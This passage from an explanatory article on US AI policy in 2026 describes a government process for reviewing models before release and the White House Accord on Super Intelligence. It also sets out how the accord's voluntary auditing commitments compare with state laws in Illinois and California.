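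An executive order of June 2 had already created a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The June letter made that process less voluntary in practice. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

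The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Congress didn't pass it, and it gives no agency the power to fine a company that fails to appoint an auditor or ignores the auditor's findings. A company can also withdraw. In Illinois, by contrast, a large developer that skips its audit will risk a civil penalty.

The accord could still have some legal effect through what the companies say about it. No one can sue a developer under the accord for not hiring an auditor. But if a large developer falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls against catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.
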